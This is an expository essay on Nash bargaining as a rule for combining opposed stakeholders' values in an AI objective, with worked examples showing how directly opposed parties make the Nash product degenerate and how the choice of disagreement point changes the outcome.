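# Nash bargaining as a way to combine human values when some stakeholders are directly opposed

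## Bargaining solutions and the case for the product of gains

Nash bargaining is a rule for choosing one outcome when several people want different things. For each available outcome, it takes how much better off each person would be than if the talks failed, and multiplies these gains together. It then picks the outcome with the largest product. John Nash introduced the rule for two parties in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), with employers and unions or two trading states in mind, and economists later extended it to any number of parties.

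Nash offered the rule as a prediction of what rational bargainers would agree to, but it can also serve as advice to an arbitrator. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, keeps these readings separate because a prediction is judged by whether it matches real negotiations, and advice by whether it is worth taking. Proposals to use the rule in artificial intelligence treat it as advice. An AI system that acts for many people who disagree needs a single objective, and the product of their gains is one candidate.

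### Utilities, lotteries and the disagreement point

Calculating the product requires a number for each outcome, which we can get from a stakeholder's choices between gambles. Suppose she prefers a Cadillac to a Buick and a Buick to a bicycle. We assign the bicycle a value of 0 and the Cadillac a value of 1, then find the lottery between those two that she considers exactly as good as a certain Buick. If that lottery gives her a 70% chance of the Cadillac, the Buick is worth 0.7. As long as her choices among lotteries meet a few consistency conditions, such as transitivity, we can score every outcome this way, and the value of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the values of its prizes. These scores make up her utility function. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed the theory in the 1940s, and the consistency conditions are named after them.

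The values 0 and 1 were arbitrary. Nash notes that if a utility function u describes someone's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperature with different zeros and degree sizes. An outsider therefore can't tell from the numbers whether one stakeholder's step from 0 to 1 matters more than another's.

Each outcome can be plotted as a point on a graph with one axis for each stakeholder's utility, and these points form the feasible set. Lotteries count as outcomes too. In Kıbrıs's example, a couple who cannot agree between the park and the cinema can toss a coin, which gives each of them the average of their utilities for the two. Lotteries with different odds fill in the straight line between any two points, so the feasible set is convex, meaning it has no dents or holes. The Pareto frontier is the part of its outer edge where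 nobody can gain without someone else losing.

The bargaining problem also includes a disagreement point, which gives the utilities that stakeholders have if they reach no agreement. A stakeholder's gain from an outcome is her utility at that outcome minus her utility at the disagreement point. In a real negotiation, anyone can end the talks without agreement, so the permitted outcomes are those that leave no one worse off than at the disagreement point.

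The disagreement point is much harder to identify when nobody is actually negotiating. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) models an undecided person's choice as a bargain between rival moral theories. No fact determines what would happen if the bargaining failed, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt had to choose a disagreement point. They listed several candidates, including the worst outcome for each party, a lottery over who decides, and doing nothing. The designer of an AI objective must also choose a disagreement point, and much of the trouble with opposed stakeholders stems from that choice.

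### Nash's theorem

For two stakeholders with utilities u₁ and u₂ and disagreement utilities d₁ and d₂, the Nash solution is the permitted outcome that maximises

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂).

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack swap nine household goods without money. The product of their gains is largest when Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and Jack gives Bill a pen, a toy and a knife. On the utilities in Nash's table, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4, which would raise the total from 17 to 18 but lower the product to 56. Maximizing the product instead of the total therefore results in a slightly smaller total but more even gains.

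Why multiply, though, when there are so many other ways to combine two numbers? Nash's answer was a theorem. He wrote down conditions that any reasonable solution should meet and showed that only the product meets them all. In the now standard form there are four:

- Pareto optimality: no other feasible outcome is better for one stakeholder and at least as good for the rest.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from every stakeholder's side, everyone gets the same gain.
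- Scale invariance: replacing someone's u by au + b, which changes nothing about what that person wants, does not change the outcome.
- Contraction independence: if some outcomes drop out of the feasible set, but the chosen one stays in and the disagreement point does not move, it remains the choice.

The proof starts by moving the disagreement point to (0, 0) and rescaling both utilities so that the outcome with the largest product is at (1, 1), which scale invariance allows. No feasible outcome can now have utilities that add up to more than 2. If one did, mixing a small chance of it into the outcome at (1, 1) would push the product above 1, the maximum. The whole feasible set therefore lies on one side of the line u₁ + u₂ = 2, and we can draw a large symmetric square around it with an edge on that line. Symmetry and Pareto optimality make (1, 1) the solution for the square. Since the feasible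 set lies inside the square and contains (1, 1), contraction independence makes (1, 1) its solution too.

With more stakeholders, the product has more factors, and each can carry a weight. The weighted rule maximises (u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × … × (uₙ − dₙ)^pₙ, where the weights p₁ to pₙ add up to 1. Equal weights give the symmetric rule. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that, because x^a times x^b equals x^(a+b), a thousand people with identical preferences have the same influence whether they enter one by one or as a single bloc with their combined weight.

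Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum of log gains. With equal weights, doubling a small gain adds as much to this sum as doubling a large one. As anyone's gain shrinks towards zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so the rule strongly favours outcomes in which every stakeholder gains something.

### The rival rules, and one pie

The product has three main alternatives. The utilitarian sum maximises w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ for some fixed weights w and does not depend on the disagreement point. Maximin picks the permitted outcome with the largest value of min(uᵢ − dᵢ), the smallest gain. Its refinement, leximin, breaks ties by the second smallest gain, then the third, and so on. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky axiomatised in 1975, maximises the smallest value of (uᵢ − dᵢ)/(mᵢ − dᵢ), where mᵢ is the most stakeholder i could get at any permitted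 outcome. With two stakeholders, this gives both the same fraction of their largest possible gain.

The bargaining rules give different results even when two people are dividing a single pie. Kıbrıs and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, each work through a version of this example. Ann gets a share x and has utility x. Ben gets the rest and has utility √(1 − x), so he values each extra slice less than the last and would prefer a modest certain share to a gamble on the whole pie. If they fail to agree, both get nothing.

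The Nash solution maximises the product of gains, x√(1 − x). Setting the derivative to zero gives 2(1 − x) = x, so x = 2/3. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both parties the same fraction of their maximum utility. Each party's maximum is 1, so x = √(1 − x), which gives x ≈ 0.618. Maximin gives the same result because equal fractions are equal gains when the maximums are equal. The unweighted sum, x + √(1 − x), is largest when √(1 − x) = 1/2, at x = 3/4.

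The last column of the table shows the result when Ben's utility is written as 2√(1 − x), which represents the same preferences as before.

| Rule | Ann's share | Utilities (Ann, Ben) | Ann's share after doubling Ben's numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | 0.750 | 0.750, 0.500 | 0 |
| Nash | 0.667 | 0.667, 0.577 | 0.667 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.618, 0.618 | 0.618 |
| Maximin | 0.618 | 0.618, 0.618 | 0.828 |

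A change of units alone moves the sum from giving Ann three quarters of the pie to giving her none of it. Maximin moves the other way, because Ben now looks easy to satisfy. Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky stay put. (Garrido-Merchán lists Kalai-Smorodinsky as sensitive to scale, which is a slip: scale invariance is one of the axioms that characterise it, as Kıbrıs sets out.)

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions differ in their fourth axiom. Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced contraction independence with monotonicity, which requires that a stakeholder not end up worse off when new options appear and the most that the others could hope for stays the same. The Nash solution can violate this. Suppose the feasible set has corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75), with disagreement at (0, 0). Nash gives both stakeholders 0.75. If the last corner is replaced with (1, 0.7), every old outcome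 is still available, and for any given utility of the first stakeholder the second can have at least as much as before. Yet the Nash solution moves to (1, 0.7), and the second stakeholder loses. Kalai-Smorodinsky gives both about 0.77. This is a drawback of Nash's axioms, and how serious it is depends on how often an AI system's options grow and how much people would resent losing when they do.

With the original numbers, every rule in the table also gives Ben less than half the pie. This is a general pattern for Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky. Kıbrıs cites a 1981 theorem by Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler that, under these rules, a bargainer does better when the opponent becomes more risk-averse. That is plausible as a forecast of haggling but uncomfortable as advice to an arbitrator, since being cautious is hardly a reason to deserve less.

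### What the product has going for it

The most important argument for the product, shown in the table's last column, is that it doesn't require putting people's utilities on a common scale, which nobody knows how to do. Doubling one stakeholder's numbers doubles every product, so the largest remains the largest. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, uses this distinction to divide bargaining theory. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions treat utilities only as representations of preferences, while the sum and the equal-gains rule need utilities to mean the same thing for everyone. He also gives scale invariance a moral justification that doesn't depend on our inability to compare utilities. If utility measures how much someone would pay for a share of what is being divided, the axiom stops a stakeholder from getting a smaller share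 merely because she would pay less for a share of any size.

Because the unweighted product is symmetric, it treats two stakeholders in the same position the same way. A designer who wants to favour someone has to do it openly, through the weights or the disagreement point.

The Nash solution also gives people a reason to take part. It permits only outcomes that leave everyone at least as well off as the fallback, and when everyone can gain, everyone does. Maximizing the sum doesn't guarantee this. When Ben's numbers are doubled, it leaves Ann exactly as well off as if she had refused to deal, and in other problems it leaves people worse off than that.

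This last argument is central to the contractualist case for bargaining in AI. Contractualism holds that the right rules are the ones people would agree to under fair conditions. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that AI systems should aim at such agreements because they produce mutual benefit and avoid domination, meaning one party imposing its view on the rest. They use the Nash product of everyone's gains over a non-cooperative baseline as one way to define the ideal agreement precisely. Their system would rarely compute this product. It would choose among less demanding methods, from following a settled rule to simulating a negotiation between the people affected, and pick the one with the highest expected product minus a penalty for the resources it uses. Doubling one person's utilities doubles the product but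 not the penalty, so the choice of method depends on the units used to measure utility, even though the ideal agreement does not.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, has suggested Nash bargaining for a system with several users. The fallback, or disagreement point, draws on what smaller groups of those users would have chosen. Kosoy treats the product of gains as the standard tool and the choice of disagreement point as the open problem.

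These arguments single out the product less than its supporters sometimes suggest. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also ignores units, treats people symmetrically and leaves no one below the fallback. Part of the case for preferring Nash is its link to actual haggling. In a model by Ariel Rubinstein, two people take turns proposing a split, and each rejection multiplies the value of the pie by a factor δ below 1. The responder accepts anything at least as good as becoming the proposer one round later, so the proposer's share σ satisfies σ = 1 − δσ, which makes it 1/(1 + δ). In Garrido-Merchán's figures, the proposer takes two thirds when δ is 0.5, 0.526 when it is 0.9, and 0.5025 when it is 0.99. As δ approaches 1, meaning that people lose less by waiting, the advantage of going first disappears and the split approaches the Nash solution. That result holds beyond this simple case, and it matters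 to a contractualist, who wants to know what people would in fact agree to. It is not decisive, because Kıbrıs also reports a game, due to Hervé Moulin, that leads to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

### Where the sum and the minimum agree

Scott Garrabrant (2022), in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, gives another argument, aimed at people drawn to both adding utilities and protecting the worst-off. Garrabrant imagines choosing without knowing which person one will turn out to be. A utilitarian in that position maximises average expected utility, and an egalitarian maximises the worst case. Both need a scale for each person's utility. The utilitarian also needs a probability of being each person, while the egalitarian needs a zero point for each person's utility. Garrabrant thinks the probabilities and zero points might be settled on independent grounds, but sees no hope of doing the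 same for the scales.

The missing utility scales can be derived from the probabilities and the zero points. If these are fixed, lotteries are allowed, and some outcome gives everyone a positive gain, then the utilities can be scaled so that maximizing their probability-weighted sum and maximizing their minimum both give the same outcome, the Nash solution.

The scaling comes from Nash's proof, which multiplies each person's utility by a constant so that their gain at the Nash solution is 1. In the pie example, Ann's utility becomes 1.5x and Ben's becomes √(3(1 − x)), and both equal 1 at x = 2/3. Their sum is also highest there, because giving Ann slightly more pie raises her utility at a rate of 1.5 per unit of pie and lowers Ben's at the same rate. No outcome has an average gain above 1, so one person's gain can exceed 1 only if someone else's falls below 1. The Nash solution therefore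 also maximizes the smallest gain.

The mathematics predates Garrabrant's essay. Rachmilevitch credits John Harsanyi with first showing, in 1959, that such a scaling exists, and Lloyd Shapley with a more general version in 1969. Garrabrant corrected the essay's original claim of uniqueness after a reader's question. With three or more people, several scalings can make the sum and the minimum agree, at different outcomes, unless everyone must also end up with the same rescaled utility.

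With two people, the result implies that the Nash solution always lies between the outcomes that the sum and equal gains would select, even in the original units. In the pie example, 0.667 lies between 0.750 and 0.618. In a later article, Rachmilevitch shows that this can fail with three people. Suppose three people divide a pie and their utilities are 3, 2 and ½ times their shares. Maximizing the sum gives everything to the first person, so the second gets 0. Equalizing gains gives each person a utility of 0.35. The Nash solution cuts the pie into thirds and gives the second person 0.67, more than either alternative does. The product therefore always falls between the other two solutions for two stakeholders, but it can't be relied on to do so for the larger groups that an AI system would serve.

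A deeper reason for caution about what the result proves is that the scales come out of the calculation and depend on which outcomes are available. Adding an option may change them even if nobody's preferences change. A utilitarian who believes there are facts about how much things matter to different people has no reason to accept such scales, and can reply that the sum and the minimum agree only because someone chose the units to make them agree. The result is much more attractive to those who think there are no such facts.

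Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, raise a related objection: neither the Nash nor the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution amounts to maximising a group preference that obeys the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions. For example, suppose one option gives two stakeholders gains of 1 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 1. Each option has a product of 0, but a coin toss between them gives each stakeholder an expected gain of ½, for a product of ¼, so the Nash solution prefers the coin toss. A single agent who obeyed the conditions would never strictly prefer a gamble to each of its prizes. Anyone who thinks tossing a coin is fairer than handing the prize to either person will count this in Nash's favour. Peitler and Schlag, who want the group to be as consistent as its members, instead recommend adding utilities after setting each person's worst option to 0 and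 best to 1. Like the bargaining solutions, this sum does not depend on the original units of utility.

All of this assumes that everyone can gain at once. Garrabrant states this assumption outright, Nash considered only cases where both parties could benefit, and Kıbrıs notes that the usual definition of a bargaining problem excludes degenerate cases where no agreement makes everybody better off. The assumption fails if two stakeholders want exactly opposite things and the fallback is one of the available outcomes. Whatever one gains the other loses, so at every outcome at least one of them has a gain of zero or less, and no choice of scale can turn a gain of zero into a gain of 1.

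## What happens when two stakeholders are directly opposed

Two stakeholders are directly opposed when whatever helps one hurts the other at a fixed rate. If a is A's utility and b is B's, this means that at every feasible outcome

b = k − ca,

where k is a constant and c is a positive number. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe the simplest case. If only two options exist and two parties rank them in opposite orders, the only compromises are lotteries between the two, and the feasible set is a straight line that slopes downwards. Any yes-or-no question, taken on its own, therefore puts the people who disagree about it in direct opposition.

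Suppose the disagreement point is itself a feasible outcome or lottery, such as the status quo or a coin toss. Then it lies on the same line, so the disagreement utilities a₀ and b₀ satisfy b₀ = k − ca₀. Subtracting this equation from the one above gives

b − b₀ = −c(a − a₀).

B's gain is a negative multiple of A's gain. Neither gain can be negative at a permitted outcome, so both must be zero. The Nash product is therefore zero at every permitted outcome, however many other stakeholders there are and however much they gain. Giving A and B less weight, even a thousandth of the total each, doesn't help, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero.

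The derivation assumes a feasible disagreement point, and most natural fallbacks are feasible. Narahari (2012), in *The Two Person Bargaining Problem*, notes that theorists always choose a feasible one, although the mathematics doesn't require it. He suggests, as one option, giving each party the utility it could guarantee itself even if the other party tried to hurt it. For two directly opposed parties, von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that these guarantees also lie on the line, which leaves nothing to bargain over. A designer can avoid the zero by placing the disagreement point below the line, at a pair of utilities that no outcome would produce, but the solution then depends on which pair the designer picks.

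### A monument and a clinic

Suppose a town must decide whether to build a monument in its main square and how extensive a clinic programme to run. A wants the monument and B wants the square left as it is. If m is the chance that the town builds the monument, A's utility is m and B's is 1 − m. C cares only about the clinic programme, and C's utility is its extent h, which runs from 0 (no clinic) to 1 (the full programme). A and B don't care about the clinic. If the three fail to agree, the town does nothing, so the fallback is m = 0 and h = 0.

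Relative to this fallback, A gains m, B gains −m and C gains h. B would lose from any m above zero, so every permitted outcome has m = 0. The Nash product is then 0 × 0 × h, which is zero whether the town opens a full clinic or none. Maximizing the product therefore gives no reason to provide the clinic, even though C would gain and nobody would lose.

Requiring Pareto optimality as a tie-break gives the right answer in this version of the problem, because the full clinic is the only Pareto optimal outcome among those tied. Narahari proves that this always works for two stakeholders. If one of them could gain at some permitted outcome and the other at a different one, a coin toss between those outcomes would give both a gain, and the problem would not be degenerate. So in a degenerate problem, at least one of them cannot gain at any permitted outcome, and the other can have as much as possible.

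With more stakeholders, Pareto optimality may not determine the outcome. Suppose C and D want clinics in different districts and must share one budget. Every split that spends the whole budget is Pareto optimal but has a Nash product of zero, because A and B gain nothing. Maximizing the product of gains for only those who can gain, C and D, would divide the budget equally. An axiom due to Terje Lensberg supports this answer. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a study of bargains between agents who can never interact, explains the axiom and finds it very appealing. It requires that if some parties' utilities stay fixed and the others renegotiate, the others should get the same utilities as before. With A and B fixed at the fallback, C and D face an ordinary two-party problem, and its Nash solution gives each half the budget.

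But suppose the clinic depends on a donor who wants peace in the town and will pay only to the extent that A and B compromise over the monument. Then h can be at most twice the smaller of m and 1 − m. The full clinic is available at m = ½, and no clinic at m = 0 or m = 1. B still rejects any m above zero, so the only permitted outcome is the fallback, and C gets nothing.

A tie-break can't help C in this version because there are no ties. The fallback is even Pareto optimal, since every alternative is worse for B. The problem is the requirement that nobody do worse than under the fallback. When two stakeholders are directly opposed, any change on the disputed issue makes one of them worse off, so the requirement permits only outcomes that leave that issue where the fallback put it. Other stakeholders can't get anything that depends on changing it.

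How much C can get then depends on the fallback for an issue that C doesn't care about. C could get a fifth of the clinic if the town's default were a 10% chance of a monument, and all of it if the default were a coin toss. Garrido-Merchán notes that designers must specify each party's fallback but usually leave it implicit. When stakeholders are directly opposed, that choice determines the outcome of their dispute and may also determine what other people get.

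A contractualist might defend the result because B has a claim to the fallback and the rule exists to protect such claims. This is reasonable when the fallback has some moral standing, such as when B owns the square. It is much weaker when the fallback is just the status quo and B's loss is modest compared with the value of a clinic to a town. The Nash solution can't compare those two amounts because it ignores the units in which each side's utility is measured.

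### A general test

Direct opposition between two people is only one way for a bargaining problem to be degenerate. A general test starts by plotting each feasible outcome according to the stakeholders' gains, with the disagreement point at zero. Outcomes that would benefit everyone lie in the region where all the gains are positive. This region and the feasible set are both convex, so if they don't overlap, a flat surface (a line for two stakeholders, a plane for three) fits between them by the separating hyperplane theorem.

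Algebraically, the surface corresponds to a set of weights λ₁, …, λₙ, none of them negative and at least one positive, such that every feasible outcome satisfies

λ₁g₁ + λ₂g₂ + … + λₙgₙ ≤ 0,

where gᵢ is stakeholder i's gain. The converse also holds. If such weights exist, no outcome can give everyone a positive gain, because the weighted sum would then be positive. So a problem is degenerate exactly when there is some way of weighting the stakeholders under which no available outcome beats the disagreement point.

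The weights also show which stakeholders cannot gain anything. No gain is negative at a permitted outcome, so the weighted sum can stay at or below zero only if everyone with a positive weight gains exactly nothing. For a directly opposed pair, the weights are c for A, 1 for B and 0 for everyone else.

Three stakeholders can be jointly opposed even when no two of them are, so a search for opposed pairs can miss the conflict. Suppose three departments share a fixed budget, each wants as much as it can get, and the fallback is last year's division, which spent everything. Any two departments could gain at the expense of the third, so no pair is directly opposed. But with equal weights, the sum of all three departments' gains over the fallback is zero when the whole budget is spent and negative when any money is left over. No department can gain without another losing, so all three stay at the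 fallback.

The problem is also degenerate if even one stakeholder can't do better than the fallback. In the monument example with a fallback of m = 0, B already has the best outcome, so all the weight can go on B, and the product would be zero even if A had no opinion. If the fallback were a 30% chance of a monument, A and B would each prefer some other outcome, and the problem would be degenerate only because they oppose each other.

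*2-Player Nash and Nonsymmetric Bargaining Games* (Vazirani, 2009) gives a practical form of the test, which is to find the largest number t such that some feasible outcome gives every stakeholder a gain of at least t. If t is positive the problem is sound, and otherwise it is degenerate. Changing the units of utility can change the size of t but not whether it is positive. A computer can run this test efficiently, and when the constraints are linear it needs only linear programming, a standard optimisation method. The method also returns a "shadow price" for each stakeholder's constraint. In a degenerate problem these shadow prices are weights of the kind just described, so they show a designer which stakeholders block a joint gain.

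Running the test first is worthwhile because software usually finds the Nash solution by maximising the sum of the logarithms of the gains. In a degenerate problem, at least one of those logarithms is minus infinity at every permitted outcome, so the program has nothing to maximise. It may stop with an error or return a point that depends only on its numerical approximations.

### Opposed on some issues only

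People who disagree about everything on the agenda may still be able to bargain. Suppose the town must also decide on a road through the park, which A wants and B does not. A gives a weight of 0.8 to building the monument and 0.2 to building the road. B gives 0.8 to stopping the road and 0.2 to stopping the monument. The current plan is to build the road and no monument, which gives each of them a utility of 0.2. If the town instead builds the monument and cancels the road, each gets 0.8. Both gain 0.6, so the Nash product is 0.36.

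The swap works because A and B trade at different rates on the two issues. Giving A the monument adds 0.8 to A's utility and takes 0.2 from B's, while giving A the road adds 0.2 to A's and takes 0.8 from B's. Treutlein states the general principle that trade can help whenever such rates differ. When stakeholders are directly opposed, the rate is c everywhere. If B had A's weights, B's utility would be one minus A's at every outcome, and B would lose exactly the 0.6 that A gained from the swap. The fallback also matters, because B would have nothing to gain from any trade if the current plan were to build neither the monument nor the road.

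A good compromise option can also restore a joint gain. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, two options give the parties utilities of (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a third gives each party 0.7. If only the first two options are available and the fallback is a coin toss between them, each party has an expected utility of 0.5, and neither can gain without hurting the other. The third option gives each party 0.2 more than the coin toss.

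Conflict in the ordinary sense therefore covers much more than direct opposition. *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Xu and Luo, 2026) uses the Nash product to score algorithms that search for solutions on behalf of several decision-makers. In one of its test problems, one party wants a location close to the points (1, 1) and (3, 3), and the other wants one close to (3, 1) and (5, 3). No location is optimal for both, but many locations in between suit both tolerably well.

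A system that represents people's values too coarsely can make them look directly opposed when they are not. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) models two agents who divide a single good and have opposite preferences over how to divide it. The agents then discover that the good has several dimensions. If they weight these dimensions differently, the Nash solution after the discovery is better for both in expectation, and the benefit grows as their preferences become more complementary. In the extreme case, where each cares only about a dimension that the other ignores, the feasible set grows from a line to a rectangle and both can have everything they want. If a system asked A and B only about the monument, they would seem directly opposed, but also asking about the road would show that they are not. Closer questioning does not have this benefit if two people turn out to weight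 the dimensions in the same way.

### Almost opposed

Sometimes a joint gain exists but is tiny. If A split the weight 50.5 to 49.5 in favour of the monument, and B split it 50.5 to 49.5 in favour of stopping the road, the same swap would give each of them a gain of 0.01. The Nash solution would then be unique and the problem would pass Vazirani's test, but the rule would still behave much as it does under direct opposition.

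To see why, scale A's and B's utilities so that one's loss on the disputed issue is the other's equal gain, and let s be the total gain available to the pair. If they share it equally, each gains s/2. Moving the disputed issue by an amount t in A's favour changes the gains to s/2 + t and s/2 − t. The pair's contribution to the logarithm of the Nash product is

log(s/2 + t) + log(s/2 − t) = log(s²/4 − t²).

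At t = 0, the second derivative of this expression is −8/s². When the surplus is smaller, the curve bends more sharply, so a given move away from the even split lowers its value more. For s = 0.01, the second derivative is −80,000.

Now suppose C also wants the monument. The fallback is a coin toss over the monument and no clinic, and the town can afford the full clinic whether or not A and B compromise. C values a certain monument as highly as the full clinic, so C's utility is h + m. A and B would both like the town to clean up the square, which is worth s/2 to each of them and takes away nothing that anyone else wants. The Nash solution includes the full clinic and the clean-up. It also raises the chance of a monument above one half, by roughly s²/8 when s is small. The table gives the resulting chance, and adds the case of a thousand people with C's preferences.

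| Joint surplus s of A and B | Chance of a monument, one C | Chance of a monument, 1,000 Cs | Highest chance B permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.608 | 0.999 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.501 | 0.549 | 0.55 |
| 0.01 | 0.50001 | 0.504 | 0.505 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With a surplus of 0.01, C's wishes shift the chance of a monument by about one part in 80,000. A thousand people who share those wishes shift it by less than half a percentage point, because B's fallback caps the chance at 0.505. This may be fair if only A and B ever use the square, but if the whole town uses it, two people with opposite obsessions leave everyone else with almost no influence on the decision.

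The same thing happens to the donor's clinic. If the clean-up is worth 0.005 to each of A and B in the earlier version, where h is at most twice the smaller of m and 1 − m and the fallback is no monument, B will accept a small chance of a monument in exchange for a clean square. The gains are 0.005 + m for A, 0.005 − m for B and 2m for C, and their product is largest at m ≈ 0.0029, which gives C about 0.6% of the clinic. The tie is gone and every stakeholder gains something, as the rule guarantees, but C is hardly better off than under complete deadlock.

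### Existence, uniqueness and continuity

Most theorists follow the usual definition and exclude degenerate problems. *One-Sided Matching Markets with Endowments* (2020) calls them infeasible and does not consider them further. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2025) goes further and considers only problems in which every possible agreement gives all parties positive utility.

Treutlein also assumes that everyone can gain, and argues that this is hardly a restriction. People who can't gain from a bargain have no reason to join it, and those who can gain without hurting anyone else can all gain at once, by the same coin-toss argument that Narahari uses for two people. This is convincing for voluntary trade, but less so for an AI system that acts on behalf of a whole population, because the system also affects people who have nothing to gain.

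One of Treutlein's examples violates the assumption. If two players each act selfishly, both get 0. The other combinations of actions give them −1 and 3, −3 and −1, or −4 and 2. All of these leave player 1 below 0, so bargaining permits only the selfish outcome, and its Nash product is zero. Treutlein uses the example against a rival method, which rescales each player's utility to have the same spread across outcomes and then adds the results. That method selects −1 and 3, which leaves player 1 worse off than with no deal. Someone who thinks the two players' utilities are comparable could also use the example against bargaining, because it rules out a gain of 3 for player 2 to spare player 1 a loss of 1.

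Without the assumption that everyone can strictly gain, a solution still exists but may not be unique. If the feasible set is closed and bounded and contains the disagreement point, some permitted outcome has the largest Nash product, even if that product is zero, but other outcomes may tie with it. Vazirani therefore includes the assumption as a condition of Nash's theorem. People who apply the rule sometimes drop it. Zhao and colleagues, for example, require only a closed and convex feasible set and an outcome at least as good as the fallback for everyone, and say that these conditions guarantee a unique solution. The first version of the monument example meets all of these conditions, yet every permitted outcome ties for the largest Nash product.

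Continuity matters when estimating other people's values because it means that a small error in the feasible set or the disagreement point causes only a small error in the solution. In *Risk Sensitivity, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives and Continuity of Bargaining Solutions*, de Koster, Peters and colleagues (1983) consider two parties who can both gain, and every rule that is Pareto optimal, scale invariant and contraction independent and leaves neither party worse off than at the disagreement point. Each such rule is either a weighted Nash solution or one of two extremes, which give one party as much as possible and the other whatever remains. The weighted Nash solutions are continuous whenever both weights are positive, and the extremes are not continuous. They credit both continuity results to earlier work by Jansen and Tijs.

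Under an extreme rule, a small change in the feasible set can cause a large change in the outcome. Suppose the feasible set is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), and the rule favours the second party. It selects (1, 1), because the second party can't get more than 1 and Pareto optimality then gives the first party 1 as well. If the corner at (0, 1) is raised slightly, the rule selects that corner instead, and the first party drops from 1 to 0. The Nash solution barely moves. Treutlein takes this continuity as a sign that the Nash solution is robust to slight mistakes in specifying the problem.

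That reassurance holds only in the degenerate cases, as another version of the town's problem shows. The fallback is again a coin toss over the monument, with no clinic. C cares only about the clinic, and A and B each value a clean square at a small amount e. If the clean-up has its own funding, the Nash solution provides both the clean-up and the full clinic for any positive e. Now suppose the clean-up is funded from the clinic's budget, so that spending a share q on it leaves 1 − q for the clinic. If the chance of a monument stays at one half, the gains are eq for A, eq for B and 1 − q for C. Their product is e²q²(1 − q), which is largest at q = 2/3, whatever the value of e. The Nash solution therefore spends two-thirds of the clinic's budget on cleaning the square and leaves C with a third of the clinic.

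The size of e doesn't affect this result. Doubling q doubles A's and B's gains whatever e is, and only proportional changes in gains affect which q maximizes the Nash product. Even if A and B value the clean-up a millionth as much as the monument, it still gets two thirds of the money, because they are deadlocked over the monument and can gain only from the clean-up.

As e shrinks to zero, both versions approach the same degenerate problem, in which A and B share no interest. Yet in the limit C gets the full clinic in one version and a third of it in the other. No tie-break can agree with both, so the Nash solution cannot be extended continuously to degenerate problems. If the rule instead reports every tied outcome, the limit of the nearby solutions is always among them. *Continuity of bargaining solutions* (Jansen and Tijs, 1983) studies bargaining rules with this weaker property, called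 upper semicontinuity. It offers little guidance here, since the tied outcomes include every possible size of clinic. An AI system that had to estimate A's and B's values could therefore take away two thirds of C's clinic, or give it back, depending on whether it detected a slight shared interest in a clean square.

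## Keeping the product and moving the disagreement point

In the monument example, the product was zero because the disagreement point lay on the same line as every other outcome available to A and B. A defender of Nash bargaining can keep the product and reject that choice of disagreement point. Nash's theorem determines which outcome to choose once the disagreement point is set, but not where to set it. In their work on bargaining between moral theories, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt look for a disagreement point that makes the rule give satisfactory answers. The one in the monument example does badly on that test, because it lets C lose a clinic over a quarrel about a town square.

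### The worst outcome for each stakeholder

The most thorough fix is to use the worst-case point, which gives each stakeholder the lowest utility they would get from any available outcome. A's worst outcome is a bare square and B's is a monument, so both get 0 at this point. Their utilities add up to 1 in every real outcome, so the disagreement point lies below their line and both can gain.

With this fallback, no problem is degenerate as long as each stakeholder prefers some outcome to their worst one. The coin-toss argument for joint gains still applies, because a lottery over one such outcome for each stakeholder gives everyone a positive expected gain. Units still make no difference, because rewriting someone's utility u as au + b transforms their lowest utility in the same way as all the others.

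In the town example, the product becomes m × (1 − m) × h, where m is the chance of a monument and h is the extent of the clinic. It is largest at m = ½ and h = 1. The same outcome is also chosen when the clinic depends on the donor who wants a compromise, so C gets a full clinic in both versions.

The worst-case point also removes the jump that appeared when cleaning the square competed with the clinic for money. A and B each valued a clean square at e, and with a coin toss as the fallback, cleaning took two thirds of the clinic's budget however small e was. If a share q of the budget goes to cleaning and m is one half, A and B each gain ½ + eq over the worst-case point, and C gains 1 − q. The product is now largest at q = 0 whenever e is below ¼, so the clinic keeps its whole budget. A designer who misjudges whether A and B share a slight interest in a clean square therefore no longer risks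 taking most of the clinic's budget.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt work out the general case of two options that two parties rank in opposite orders. Give the parties weights p₁ and p₂ that add up to 1, set each party's utility to 0 at its worse option and 1 at its better one, and let λ be the chance of party 1's favourite. The weighted product is

λ^p₁ × (1 − λ)^p₂.

Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives p₁/λ = p₂/(1 − λ), so λ = p₁. This is the paper's Proposition 1, which says that when the disagreement point is the worst case, the Nash solution is a lottery with probabilities proportional to the weights. If sixty people want the monument, forty do not, and all have equal weight, the town builds it with 60% probability. Letting one randomly chosen person decide would give everyone the same expected utilities. Lemma 2 adds that the product rises steadily as λ approaches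 p₁ from either side.

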